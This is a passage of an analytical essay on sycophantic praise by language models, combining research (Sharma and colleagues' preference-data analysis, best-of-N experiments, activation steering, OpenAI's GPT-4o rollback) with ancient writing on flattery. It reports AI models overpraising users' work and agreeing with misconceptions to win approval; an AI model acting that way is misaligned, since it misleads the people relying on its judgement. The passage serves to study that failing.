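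The formula is only as accurate as its estimate of merit. A correct chemistry answer has *V* = 1 and an incorrect one *V* = 0, but two competent readers of an essay might easily differ by a fifth of the scale. With the fitted parameters, raising *V* by 0.2 for a writer who had just met expectations increases warranted praise from about 0.67 to about 1.22, so the readers' disagreement alone could determine whether a comment counts as flattery. For code, tests could show whether a program works but not whether it is well designed.

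Vennemeyer and colleagues used short contributions in brief conversations, none of them poems, essays or programs. They also never varied the claim of authorship. The user who presents a profound-sounding statement always says that they came up with it and think it profound, so those results combine the model's opinion of the statement with its response to a proud author. Attributing the same statement to somebody else would help separate the two.

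SyPr also doesn't count omitted criticism, so a reply that neither praised a bad novel nor mentioned its faults would have an excess of zero. Pulipaka and colleagues have a separate rule for a related failing, in which a model says a draft looks good but lists its serious objection among minor edits, where it is easy to miss.

### Should a beginner's work get a kinder verdict?

The fitted formula depends only on the difference between quality and expectation. The next table applies it to a school mathematics problem and shows the warranted praise for each target. It uses GPT-5.4's estimates that a five-year-old would get 8% of such problems right and a mathematics professor 99%.

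| User | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 2.98 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics professor | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Setting praise by expectations seems sensible for arithmetic, since a correct sum is more impressive from a child than from a professor. It makes much less sense for literature, and people don't review books this way. Under the formula, a masterpiece by a poet known for masterpieces and a dull poem by a poet known for dull ones both deserve praise of about 0.67, because each exactly meets expectations. However, the formula only had to reproduce annotators' judgments of short answers.

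The formula also requires an estimate of the author's ability. GPT-5.4 estimated that a mathematics professor would get 72% on economics questions when it was told the profession, but 22% when it was given a conversation with the same imaginary professor. Under the fitted formula, the lower estimate would nearly double the praise a correct answer deserves, from 1.49 to 2.82. To choose between methods of estimating ability, Vennemeyer and colleagues checked which one best matched how models praised users with a known record of correct answers. This is somewhat circular, because the models' own praise helps set the standard for judging them.

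Expectations can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and changed only what the prompt said about the student. When the prompt gave the student's race, or said the student was learning English or had a learning disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantial criticism of the same essay. Teachers have shown similar biases. First names that suggested race or sex had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit statements.

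Under SyPr's formula, some of this extra praise could look deserved, because *E* falls and *W* rises if a model assumes that a student with a disability will write badly. Ye and colleagues, however, call it implicit sycophancy when a model lowers its standards to suit its assumptions about a user's competence. Ye also worked on SyPr, so the two ideas are presumably meant to be compatible, but it is hard to see how a model could use *V* − *E* to distinguish a considerate adjustment from a condescending one.

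Deserved praise is hard to judge partly because "This is excellent" can mean that a story is excellent or that it is excellent for a first attempt. Both may be worth saying, and the second can be true of a story that no magazine would print. But it misleads when the critic leaves out "for a first attempt" and the author takes it as a judgment by ordinary standards. A critic seems right to consider the author's expected ability when praising progress, choosing which faults to mention first and deciding how gently to mention them, but not when judging whether the story works.

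Changing only the tone has a drawback too. The instructors in Zhao and colleagues' study sounded less pleased as the answers got worse, and a student could learn something from their tone before reading the details. A critic who speaks gently to every beginner gives up this signal and has to state the verdict explicitly. A first-time novelist particularly needs to hear the verdict if she is about to send her book to an agent, who will compare it with other manuscripts and not with what could be expected of her.

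## Why do flatterers and language models overpraise?

A first-time novelist may need a frank opinion of her book but not want one. Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (9.7) that poets love their own poems too much, doting on them as if they were their children. Anyone who praises such a poem gives its author something he values highly, and usually loses nothing by doing so.

### Why authors want praise

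Aristotle makes this remark while explaining why people who do favours love those they have helped more than those people love them. He compares the helpers to craftsmen, and says in Book 9 that every craftsman loves his own work more than it would love him if it came alive. This is perhaps truest of poets. He reasons that everyone loves existing, and that we exist by living and acting. A finished work is in a sense its maker in action, so the maker loves it because he loves his own existence.

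If this is right, an author's affection for his work has little to do with its quality, since a dull poem is as much his own activity as a good one. It would also explain why authors take criticism of a poem personally. In the *Rhetoric*, reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle connects the idea with flattery. He says that because we are all fond of ourselves, we enjoy whatever is our own, including our words, and so we are usually fond of our flatterers and our children. Plutarch later wrote that this self-love makes people vulnerable to flatterers.

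Prose writers feel this affection too. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2020) wrote on his blog that he looked back at some old posts about books and was "simply delighted by the flow of my own words". He admired their grace more than their insights, which he thought were hardly original, and he wondered whether artists felt the same pleasure. A reader replied with Aristotle's passage. Wolff evidently loved his sentences but still judged his ideas coolly, so the affection doesn't have to ruin an author's judgement altogether.

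An author who loves her work doesn't always want praise for it. Parents who dote on a child still take him to the doctor and hope for an accurate diagnosis, and an author who wants her poem to succeed has a similar reason to ask about its faults. Aristotle explains why praise is pleasant, but not why so many authors prefer it to advice.

### What the ancient flatterer gained

Horace's guest praised his host's verses for the sake of dinners and gifts. The arrangement suited both men, because the guest gave up nothing by praising and the dinner cost a rich man very little. The host alone decided whether to invite the guest again, and he was the person least likely to reward criticism. He never had to ask for praise, because his guests could see who was invited back.

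In his chapter on benefactors, Aristotle rejects comparing them to moneylenders, who have no friendly feeling for their debtors and want them kept safe only for what they can get out of them. The description of moneylenders fits a flatterer rather well, since a guest can sincerely hope that his host stays rich for the same reason.

Modern research on flattery between people assumes a similar motive. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) summarise flattery as praise, agreement or support that serves the speaker's own interest, often at the expense of accuracy. They point out that a flatterer doesn't have to say anything false, because he can exaggerate a real merit or leave out a fault. A guest who flatters his host to earn a dinner is therefore unlikely to be caught in a lie.

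### Training on human approval

An ancient flatterer might praise a host's work in return for dinner. Researchers have proposed that human approval during training gives language models an equivalent reward. Most of this training happens before an author shows the model her poem, so if the proposal is right, the model overpraises her because it learned to do so from other people's approval.

Sharma and colleagues examined what people had rewarded in one such body of data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection that Anthropic had used to train assistants to be helpful. A person had chosen the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. (An appendix lists 24, probably because it counts stated and implied beliefs separately.)

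They used these comparisons to predict the person's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. Sharma and colleagues estimated each α, the weight of that feature in people's choices, from the data. The logistic function σ, the S-shaped curve also used in the formula for warranted praise, turns the total into a probability. If the answers are equal on every feature, the total is 0 and the probability is 50%.

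The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on pairs the researchers had held back. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the list of features captured most of what a much larger system could learn from these choices.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. People also tended to choose the more truthful answer. If truthfulness and agreement both had a weight of 0.24, for example, a more accurate answer and one that flattered the user's opinion would each have an even chance. If the flattering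 answer also had a more confident tone, with the same weight, its chance would rise to 56%.

Six points is a small advantage in any one choice. But training repeatedly pushes the assistant towards higher scores, so a small, consistent bonus for agreement may affect the finished assistant more than it affected the people who made the choices.

The analysis can't prove that people chose answers because they agreed with the user. Users are often right, and people should prefer answers that match a correct belief. Sharma and colleagues partly dealt with this by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but GPT-4 supplied the labels and probably got some wrong.

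### Raters who are persuaded

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that people can reward sycophancy without enjoying it. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then compared replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

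The preference model for Claude 2 scored agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction above agreement if the correction came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human judges also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

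These judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They had no vanity at stake, so when they chose the wrong answer, it had presumably convinced them. Something similar could happen with poems. A rater who can't tell that a poem is bad has no reason to prefer the comment that criticises it, and the kinder comment may read better.

### Does optimising for approval increase feedback sycophancy?

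A more direct test is to optimise an assistant's answers against a preference model and see whether the assistant's comments on users' texts become more sycophantic. Reinforcement learning does this by changing the assistant. Best-of-N sampling takes less computation and does it without changing the assistant, by generating several answers and keeping the one the preference model scores highest.

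Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. They found the same rise when they examined an older Anthropic assistant and its preference model. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on ordinary text or example answers probably contributed as well. They argue that reinforcement learning would have removed this sycophancy if the preference model had strongly discouraged it.

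Papadatos and Freedman obtained a contrary result. They had OpenChat-3.5, a freely available model, write up to 32 comments on each of 100 poems, and used Starling-RM, the preference model used to train Starling-LM, to choose the best. As the number of comments increased, the chosen comment depended less on whether the user liked the poem. When they used another preference model, UltraRM, with 300 poems, this dependence increased with the number of comments. The table compares these results.

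| Preference model | Whose preferences it learned from | Method | Feedback sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's | People and models | Reinforcement learning | Rose |
| Older Anthropic model's | At least partly people | Reinforcement learning | Rose |
| UltraRM | People and models | Best of up to 32 | Rose |
| Starling-RM | Models only | Best of up to 32 | Fell |
| Starling-RM | Models only | Reinforcement learning | Rose slightly |

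The last row comes from comparing Starling-LM with OpenChat-3.5, the model its developers built it from. Starling-LM was only slightly more sycophantic, and with 100 poems the difference may be due to chance.

Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's lack of direct training on human choices may explain why it doesn't reward sycophancy. That would support the idea that human approval causes the problem. But they also note that the model whose judgements it learned from was itself prone to sycophancy, and that Starling-RM, with 7 billion parameters to UltraRM's 13 billion, may be too small to have learned to reward it. Since the two differ in both size and data, the comparison can't separate these explanations. It does show that optimising for predicted approval doesn't always make feedback more sycophantic.

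### Does evidence about agreement explain praise?

Most of this evidence concerns agreement. Sharma and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 which answer praised the user more or was kinder about the user's work. Their closest questions were about which answer was friendlier, more polite, more empathetic or more motivating, and an honest critic could be all of these. The analysis therefore does little to explain why an assistant would overpraise a poem when the user says only that she wrote it.

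Feedback sycophancy is more relevant, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more praise, since most of Starling-LM's score came from extra harshness. A preference model could raise the score just by rewarding harsh feedback on poems the user already dislikes.

There is some evidence that people reward praise itself. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded warmly to flattery from a computer, and rated the computer more highly, even when they recognised that the flattery was insincere or inaccurate. Raters who react this way would train a preference model to give higher scores to compliments, accurate or not.

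The two behaviours also seem to be distinct inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums and factual questions along with a user's answer, which was sometimes wrong. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. They made versions of the replies with and without added praise, such as "That was such an insightful question". This gave them examples of agreement with a right answer, agreement with a wrong one, and praise, in various combinations.

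Each layer of a language model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the points for replies that contained praise, then subtracted the average for replies that did not. The result is a direction that runs roughly from "no praise" to "praise". They found directions for the two kinds of agreement the same way.

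They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with right answers and agreeing with wrong ones were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.07. So the model's internal activity differs between deferring to a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right, even though both can produce the same words. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

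To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers added them to its internal activity while it was answering. In Qwen3 30B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by an average of 9.3 percentage points across the layers, and changed neither kind of agreement by more than about 0.4 points. The effect was less specific to praise in a smaller Llama model, where praise changed by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9, about a fifth as much.

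This praise was directed at the user, in short replies to questions like 18 minus 12. A comment on a poem is harder to classify, because telling an author who loves her poem that it is wonderful is both praise and agreement. The researchers also did not try to separate deserved from undeserved praise, and they say there is no benchmark of natural conversations for testing the praise results.

Agreement and praise could have the same cause even though they have separate directions in the model. A thumbs-up can reward an answer for both agreeing and complimenting, just as a dinner could reward a Roman guest for both. The experiment doesn't show how the model came to do either.

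### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval going wrong in a product. By its own account, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

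OpenAI announced the withdrawal in its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A thread on the company's forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a more complicated explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. The company believes the combination weakened its main signal, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

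Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are closer to Horace's dinner than the older preference data is, because the person who receives the compliment also gives the reward. An author told that her story is luminous can press the thumbs-up button herself. But OpenAI doesn't report how often people rated comments on their own writing, and it describes the fault as broader than flattery, since the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

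Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, much as a vain host would judge his guests by how much he had enjoyed their company.

OpenAI published this early assessment of its own update within a week of the withdrawal and without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed compared with the other changes. If the assessment is correct, it counts against a simple version of the approval theory, because the company's main training signal had been restraining the behaviour.

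### Can a system without aims flatter?

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of people who please too much (*Nicomachean Ethics* 4.6). The obsequious person (*areskos*) has no ulterior motive. He praises everything and opposes nothing because he thinks he should avoid causing pain to anyone he meets. The flatterer (*kolax*) does the same for money or what money buys. Horace's guest is plainly a flatterer, but another guest, richer than his host, might also cry "Lovely!" because he couldn't bear the silence. The host would learn nothing useful about his verses from either guest.

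An assistant looks more like Aristotle's obsequious man than his flatterer, since it gains nothing from a compliment. The preference model's score could be considered a gain, but it matters only during training. A guest who praised poems to get dinners would presumably stop soon after the dinners did, while a finished assistant keeps praising them after the scoring ends. Still, the obsequious man wants to be pleasant. If a language model wants nothing, it is neither obsequious nor a flatterer in Aristotle's sense, even if its comments closely resemble theirs.

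Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that researchers should call language models "complacent" instead of "sycophantic". In every period, they say, "sycophant" has meant a person who acts for a purpose, such as winning a lawsuit or a favour, and language models have no purposes. By "complacent" they mean that a model fails to question what users tell it because its training favoured agreement over correction. They worry that people who think of a model as a character with a fault may try to correct that character when they should be examining how its developers reward it.

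Some popular writing bears out this worry. In *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, the historian Elizabeth Stice compares assistants with the courtiers whom Machiavelli and Erasmus warned princes against. She has "no doubt that AI intends to flatter us", and adds that this is built into the design. The first claim attributes the intention to the machine, and the second seems to attribute it to the people who built it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more careful and calls sycophancy a pattern, but even it goes on to describe sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

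Du and colleagues keep the term "sycophancy" for AI, though they agree that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals. They treat it as a product of training data, objectives and design choices. They consider the term useful because it describes how an answer relates to the user. A model that calls a weak poem a triumph is affirming the person who submitted it, and researchers need a name that distinguishes this from errors such as an invented date.

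Their reply seems right as long as a writer says what the word means. "Complacent" also implies a state of mind, since in ordinary English it suggests self-satisfaction. It fits some behaviour well, such as passing over a hole in the plot, but it fits praise badly. When Claude called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" genuinely interesting, it supplied a merit that the user hadn't mentioned, which is more than leaving a claim unchallenged. Germani and Spitale say that complacency has the further advantage of being measurable, for instance by how much a model's answers change with the user's framing. But researchers already measure sycophancy in this way, without having to assume a motive.

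### Does the developer supply the motive?

Aristotle's flatterer both pleases and profits. With an assistant, the model may please the author while the company profits from the subscription. Germani and Spitale describe one such case, in which the developers are the sycophants because they deliberately exploit a model's agreeableness to keep users comfortable and coming back. In another case, well-meaning developers produce the same behaviour by accident, because agreement is an easy way to earn good ratings.

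Deliberate overpraise has a parallel in the Roman courts, where the contractor who hired the applauders Pliny describes knew that the applause he sold was insincere. The advocate knew this too, but an author who pays for an assistant and asks what it thinks of her novel presumably believes she is buying an opinion.

Commercial pressure is a plausible cause of overpraise. Germani and Spitale argue that when companies judge a product by engagement and retention, disagreement becomes costly and designing for agreeable answers makes economic sense. They don't measure this, and their main example, GPT-4o, doesn't settle it. They write that human raters had rewarded cheerful answers, whereas OpenAI's posts refer to ratings by users. This difference affects what the example shows about motive, because a company chooses and instructs its raters but mostly just receives feedback from its users.

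OpenAI's conduct fits the accidental case better, if its own account is accurate. It released the update because users liked it, which is a commercial reason as well as a friendly one, but nothing in the posts suggests that it meant to flatter anyone. It also withdrew the model within days. Flattery that customers notice is bad for business, so commercial interest may lead a company to curb crude praise but not subtler praise.

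A purely commercial explanation doesn't fit Starling-LM well. Its developers gave it away and had no subscribers to keep, yet it commented far more warmly on poems that users liked than on poems they disliked. It may, however, have inherited the habit from the commercial models whose output was used to train it.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would probably discourage praise that people tire of in a week, but it might do little about praise that an author enjoys for years because she never sends the book to anyone else.

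## What harm did ancient writers see in flattering an author?

Horace says in the *Ars Poetica* (450–452) that an honest critic will not ask, "Why should I offend a friend for a trifle?" Such trifles, he warns, will bring the friend serious trouble once people have laughed at him and received him badly. Horace was thinking of authors who publish, since one who only enjoys her friends' praise has little to fear from other readers.

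The critic in these lines is a real friend who keeps quiet out of tact, not in hope of a dinner, and Horace thinks his silence can still do serious harm. The Latin for "laughed at" (*derisum*) comes from the same verb as *derisor*, the mocker who weeps over his host's verses a few lines earlier. A poet whom a mocker praises in private may later be mocked openly in public.

### How a trifle becomes serious

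Earlier in the poem, Horace says that a few blots don't offend him in a poem with many beauties. But he is less patient with repeated faults. A copyist who keeps making the same mistake after a warning has no excuse, and people laugh at a harpist who always fluffs the same note. A friend who ignores a trifle such as a clumsy line may therefore do little damage to that poem but much more to later ones, because the poet may keep repeating the fault.

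Horace also thinks that poets have less room for error than other people. A middling lawyer is still of some use, but men, gods and booksellers do not put up with a middling poet. He compares a mediocre poem to bad music at a good dinner, because the guests could have enjoyed the dinner without the music. On this view, a friend who calls a passable poem good harms its author more than one who overrates a passable legal speech harms the lawyer.

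Horace's warning depends on the public being a better judge than the friend, and he gives reasons to doubt this. He complains that not every critic can hear an unmusical line, so Roman poets are given licence they haven't earned. He also concedes that a play with no art may please the public if it has some fine passages. A flattered poet could therefore publish faulty work and still be admired. The warning is most convincing for faults that an ordinary audience would notice.

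Horace ends the poem with a mad poet who wanders about spouting verses and falls into a well, where nobody helps him because he may have jumped in on purpose. Horace doesn't attribute the man's condition to too much praise, though a reader could easily do so because the scene comes straight after the warning about trifles. He claims not to know why the man keeps writing, and suggests that the man may have defiled his ancestors' ashes.

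### The tyrant's verses at Olympia

The best-known ancient story of a flattered poet's public failure concerns Dionysius I, who ruled the Sicilian city of Syracuse from 405 to 367 BC. Diodorus told it some three centuries later in *The Historical Library of Diodorus the Sicilian*. During a long peace with Carthage, Dionysius took up poetry, sent for poets from far and near, and asked them to judge his work. They praised it "for their own interest", in Booth's 1814 translation, and he became prouder of his poems than of his conquests.

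One of Dionysius's guests was Philoxenus, an excellent composer of dithyrambs, a kind of choral song. At a feast, Dionysius asked him about some of his own bad verses, and Philoxenus answered too plainly. Dionysius blamed envy and sent him to work in the quarries. Friends got Philoxenus released the next day, and Dionysius invited him to another feast, sang more of his verses and again asked his opinion. Philoxenus called the guards and told them to take him back to the quarries.

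Dionysius laughed this off, but he and the other poets asked Philoxenus to be less frank. Philoxenus promised to both tell the truth and please the tyrant. When Dionysius next recited a mournful passage, Philoxenus called it "Pitiful!", in a modern translation quoted in Imperium Romanum's *Bold critique of poetry*. Dionysius thought he meant that it was deeply moving, but the other guests understood that he meant it was bad.

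Dionysius then sent performers with fine voices to sing his poems at the Olympic Games. The voices charmed the audience at first, but when people thought about the poems themselves, they laughed and walked away. According to Diodorus, Dionysius grew more melancholy each day until he raged like a madman, crying out that everyone envied him and was plotting against him. He had many of his friends executed on false charges and banished others, including Philistus and his own brother Leptines, who had both served him well in war. He later allowed these two to return.

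If the story is true, flattery led Dionysius to send bad poems to Olympia and gave him a reason to dismiss the verdict there. Accomplished poets had told him that his work was superb, so he could easily attribute any disagreement to envy, as he had already done with Philoxenus. But his temper also encouraged the flattery. After he sent one guest to the quarries for an honest answer, fear of the same punishment gave the others a stronger reason than greed to praise his next poem.

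### How much of the story is true?

The order of events is doubtful. Diodorus tells the whole story under 386 BC, when there were no Olympic Games, and the next festival in his narrative comes two years later. He may have combined events from several years. Sanders, in *Dionysius I of Syracuse and the Validity of the Hostile Tradition*, dates an attack on Dionysius by the Athenian orator Lysias to the games of 388 BC. If Dionysius's verses were performed at the same festival, some of the audience may have been laughing at the tyrant more than at his poetry.

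Sanders argues that ancient attacks on Dionysius's writing were "at root political". Athenian comic poets made fun of Dionysius after an attempt to ally Athens with Syracuse failed. A character in a comedy by Ephippus hopes that his worst enemy will have to learn Dionysius's plays. Late in his life, when relations with Athens had improved, Dionysius won a prize with his tragedy *The Ransom of Hector*. Sanders considers this victory as much political as literary. If Sanders is right about both, neither the mockery nor the prize is good evidence of how well Dionysius wrote.

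The punishments also have other explanations. One tradition says that Philoxenus was sent to the quarries for seducing the tyrant's mistress, Galatea. Plutarch, whom Sanders cites, attributes Philistus's exile to his marriage to a daughter of Leptines, Dionysius's brother. Sanders thinks this marriage threatened the family alliances that Dionysius's power depended on. Dionysius might well have banished Leptines and Philistus for that reason, regardless of how his poems were received at Olympia.

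Sanders considers Diodorus relatively free of the hostile gossip about Dionysius, so the story is probably not mere slander. Dionysius certainly wrote tragedies, and he seems to have quarrelled with the writers at his court. But the neat sequence from flattery to ridicule, madness and murder is what a moralist would want, so the story is best read as an anecdote about what Greeks thought flattery could do to a powerful author.

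### Why rich men's sons ride well

Dionysius could blame the failure of his poems on his audience's envy, but a rider who falls off can hardly make that excuse. Plutarch reports that Carneades, a philosopher of the second century BC, used to say that the sons of kings and rich men learn to ride but learn nothing else properly. Their teacher praises them and their wrestling partner lets them win, but the horse doesn't know or care who is rich and throws anyone who can't ride.

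Flattery harms a pupil's skill by hiding the mistakes he has to find before he can correct them. Plutarch adds that flatterers call a rich man an orator and a poet and, if he likes, a painter, a musician and a fast runner. When the runner Crison of Himera let Alexander the Great win a race, Alexander noticed and was angry. He could presumably tell from the way Crison ran, but a poet doesn't have that clue when a listener falsely praises his poem.

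Horace makes a similar contrast between poetry and sport. He says that people who can't handle a ball, a hoop or a quoit stay off the field because the spectators would laugh, but people who know nothing of verse write it anyway. Spectators see a bad throw immediately, whereas a poet may work for years before he recites to anyone but his guests.

Carneades's remark is weak evidence. Horses were expensive, so rich boys would have ridden better than most people even if all their teachers had been honest. They may also have preferred riding to grammar. A test of the claim would compare how well rich and poor boys did in subjects where a teacher could hide their mistakes and in subjects where he couldn't, but no ancient writer is known to have made this comparison. The explanation is still sensible, and an experiment could prove it wrong, which is an advantage over most ancient warnings about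 flattery.

### Applause in the classroom

In *Institutio Oratoria*, his work on the education of an orator, Quintilian describes boys who flattered one another even though no patron paid them. When a boy gave a practice speech, called a declamation, in front of the class, the others leaned forward, ready to spring up, and rushed forward shouting at the end of each sentence. Quintilian says that the success of a declamation consisted in this kind of applause.

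The boys became vain. They also grew so used to their classmates' shouts of approval that they resented the master when he praised them less than they expected, even though his praise might be fair. This resentment seems the more serious effect, because the master was the one listener who could tell them what was wrong.

Quintilian is a better witness than Carneades because he was a teacher and had presumably seen such boys. But he also had a grievance, since he was the sort of teacher whose praise they found disappointing. He reports that the boys were vain and spiteful, but not that their speeches got worse. It is reasonable to infer that they learned less, since people seldom take advice from someone they resent, but he doesn't say so in this passage.

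The boys who shouted praise may have lost something too, because a boy who jumped up at the end of every sentence got no practice in telling good sentences from bad. Choosing what to praise was evidently part of the training, since Quintilian wants the master to notice which points each boy praises when the master declaims, and to be pleased when the boy shows sound judgement.

Quintilian still valued praise. In a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *The Ideal Student* (2015), he asks for a pupil who is excited by praise, delights in glory and would weep if another boy beat him. Ambition will feed such a pupil, criticism will sting him, and his teacher need never fear that he will be lazy. Quintilian recognises that fear restrains some pupils and cripples others. But indiscriminate applause would probably spoil his ideal pupil fastest, because praise can drive a boy to work only while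 he believes he has to earn it.

### Bion's field

Plutarch says that false and excessive praise puffs a man up and ruins him. He is answering the philosopher Bion, who had said that if he could make a field fertile by praising it, he would be wrong to dig it instead. Bion concluded that there is nothing improper in praising a man if the praise alone makes him productive. Anyone who has encouraged a discouraged writer will see his point, but Plutarch calls the argument silly because praise does a field no harm.

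Plutarch's reply answers only part of Bion's argument. Bion's claim is conditional, and Plutarch doesn't show that praise never makes people productive, but points out a risk that a farmer doesn't run. In an older English version, in an 1874 edition of Plutarch, he accepts the condition outright ("'Tis granted") before stating the difference, though in Babbitt's translation the condition reads as the end of Bion's own argument. Either way, the disagreement depends on how often praise encourages people and how often it spoils them, and neither philosopher had data on this.

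It is also easier to observe that an author is "puffed up" than that he is "ruined". Most people have met a conceited author, but such an author may write as well as ever and enjoy himself more. To call him ruined, one has to believe that a false idea of oneself is bad in itself. Plutarch believed this. At the beginning of the essay, where he discusses self-love, he calls the flatterer an enemy of the god at Delphi, whose maxim was "Know thyself". A reader who doesn't share this ideal could accept everything Plutarch observed and still consider the conceited author fortunate.

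### What happens to the flatterer

In *De Amicitia*, a dialogue on friendship translated by Falconer in 1923, Cicero considers what flattery does to the flatterer. The main speaker, Laelius, a statesman of the previous century, says that flattery is unworthy of a friend and even of a free man, because we live one way with a tyrant and another with a friend. His example is Gnatho, a hanger-on in a comedy by Terence, who says no when his patron says no and yes when his patron says yes. Laelius thinks nothing could be as pliant as the soul of a man who changes at someone else's nod.

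For Laelius this makes friendship impossible, because he believes that friends become almost one soul, which can hardly happen if one of them doesn't have a constant soul. Aristotle had made a related point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (4.3). He says that a man of great soul will not arrange his life around anyone except a friend, since that would be slavish, and that all flatterers are therefore servile.

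These writers were applying a moral ideal more than reporting an injury. Gnatho seems quite content. Martial flattered the emperor Domitian for money but still saw through the applause at Pomponius's banquet, so flattery had evidently not destroyed his judgement. The ideal also belongs to people who were in a position to live by it. Two of the applauders Pliny complained about were slaves of fourteen or fifteen, and it would be odd to reproach them for conduct unworthy of a free man.

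Lucian's salaried scholar comes closer to suffering an observable harm, because he is educated enough to know that the verses he has to praise are bad. The better his taste, the more unpleasant the work is likely to be. Lucian exaggerates for comic effect, but readers can see why the scholar is miserable without sharing Aristotle's idea of greatness. People who refused to flatter could also suffer, if we believe Juvenal's speaker, who leaves Rome after losing his place to better flatterers.

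Some philosophers argue that designing an AI to be deferential could wrong the AI itself. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) argues that making AIs willing servants would violate their autonomy if they had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) appeals to self-respect and limits its argument to systems whose moral standing is similar to a human's. Pruss (2026) objects to making a person for any purpose of ours, even so that it can live its own free life, so his argument counts against a blunt artificial critic as much as a servile one. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* defends designing robots that want to serve. Chomanski thinks that making humanlike AI servants may be immoral but that criminal law should not forbid it, except perhaps for extremely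 servile ones. A passage quoted by rgb on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that some versions of utilitarianism would permit happy servants. These arguments are about servitude in general. Bales's and Schwitzgebel's objections would apply to an assistant that praises bad poems only if it had the necessary moral status, which nobody has established for current systems.

### Does flattery harm only those who welcome it?

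Laelius also argues that flattery, however deadly, can harm only the man who receives it and delights in it (97), which would shift much of the blame from the flatterer to the author. The man who already flatters himself listens most readily to flatterers. Many people would rather seem good than be good, and they treat a compliment as proof of their merits (98). A joke in another scene from Terence depends on the listener wanting praise. A boastful soldier asks whether a woman sent him many thanks, and his hanger-on replies, "Millions".

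There is some truth in this, since a compliment that an author disbelieves is unlikely to make him conceited. But Laelius adds that steadier men should also beware of the crafty flatterer, who pretends to argue and then gives in, so that his victim seems to have seen further (99). The victim may enjoy winning the argument, but he hasn't asked for a compliment and doesn't know he has received one.

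Laelius is also rather optimistic about how easily people see through flattery. He says even an ignorant public assembly can usually tell a smooth talker from a serious man, and he recalls that the Romans rejected a bill Gaius Papirius had recommended with flattery. Falconer adds in a note that the bill came back after the date of the dialogue and passed.

Flattering an author can also harm people who receive no praise. In Diodorus's story, Philoxenus goes to the quarries and the tyrant's friends die. Laelius overlooked such victims, perhaps because he was discussing friendship between two people, but his account of the flatterer's pliant soul implies that flattery harms the flatterer too.

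The claim also fails for an author who isn't vain. Suppose a poet wants to know whether his poem is ready, and his friend says that it is, to spare his feelings. The poet publishes it and people laugh. He is harmed because he relied on false information, whether or not it delighted him. Horace warns about this case, while Laelius's explanation fits the tyrant of Syracuse much better.

A poet who refuses to believe any praise may escape conceit, but he still doesn't know whether his poem is any good. Laelius says (92) that pretence is wicked because it corrupts truth and takes away the power to recognise it. He also quotes Cato's remark that bitter enemies serve some men better than pleasant friends, because the enemies often tell the truth. But enemies have their own reasons for laughing, as some of the crowd at Olympia may have had, so the poet may discount their laughter as spite, just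 as he discounts his friends' praise as flattery.

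## What harm has been measured in people whom machines praise?

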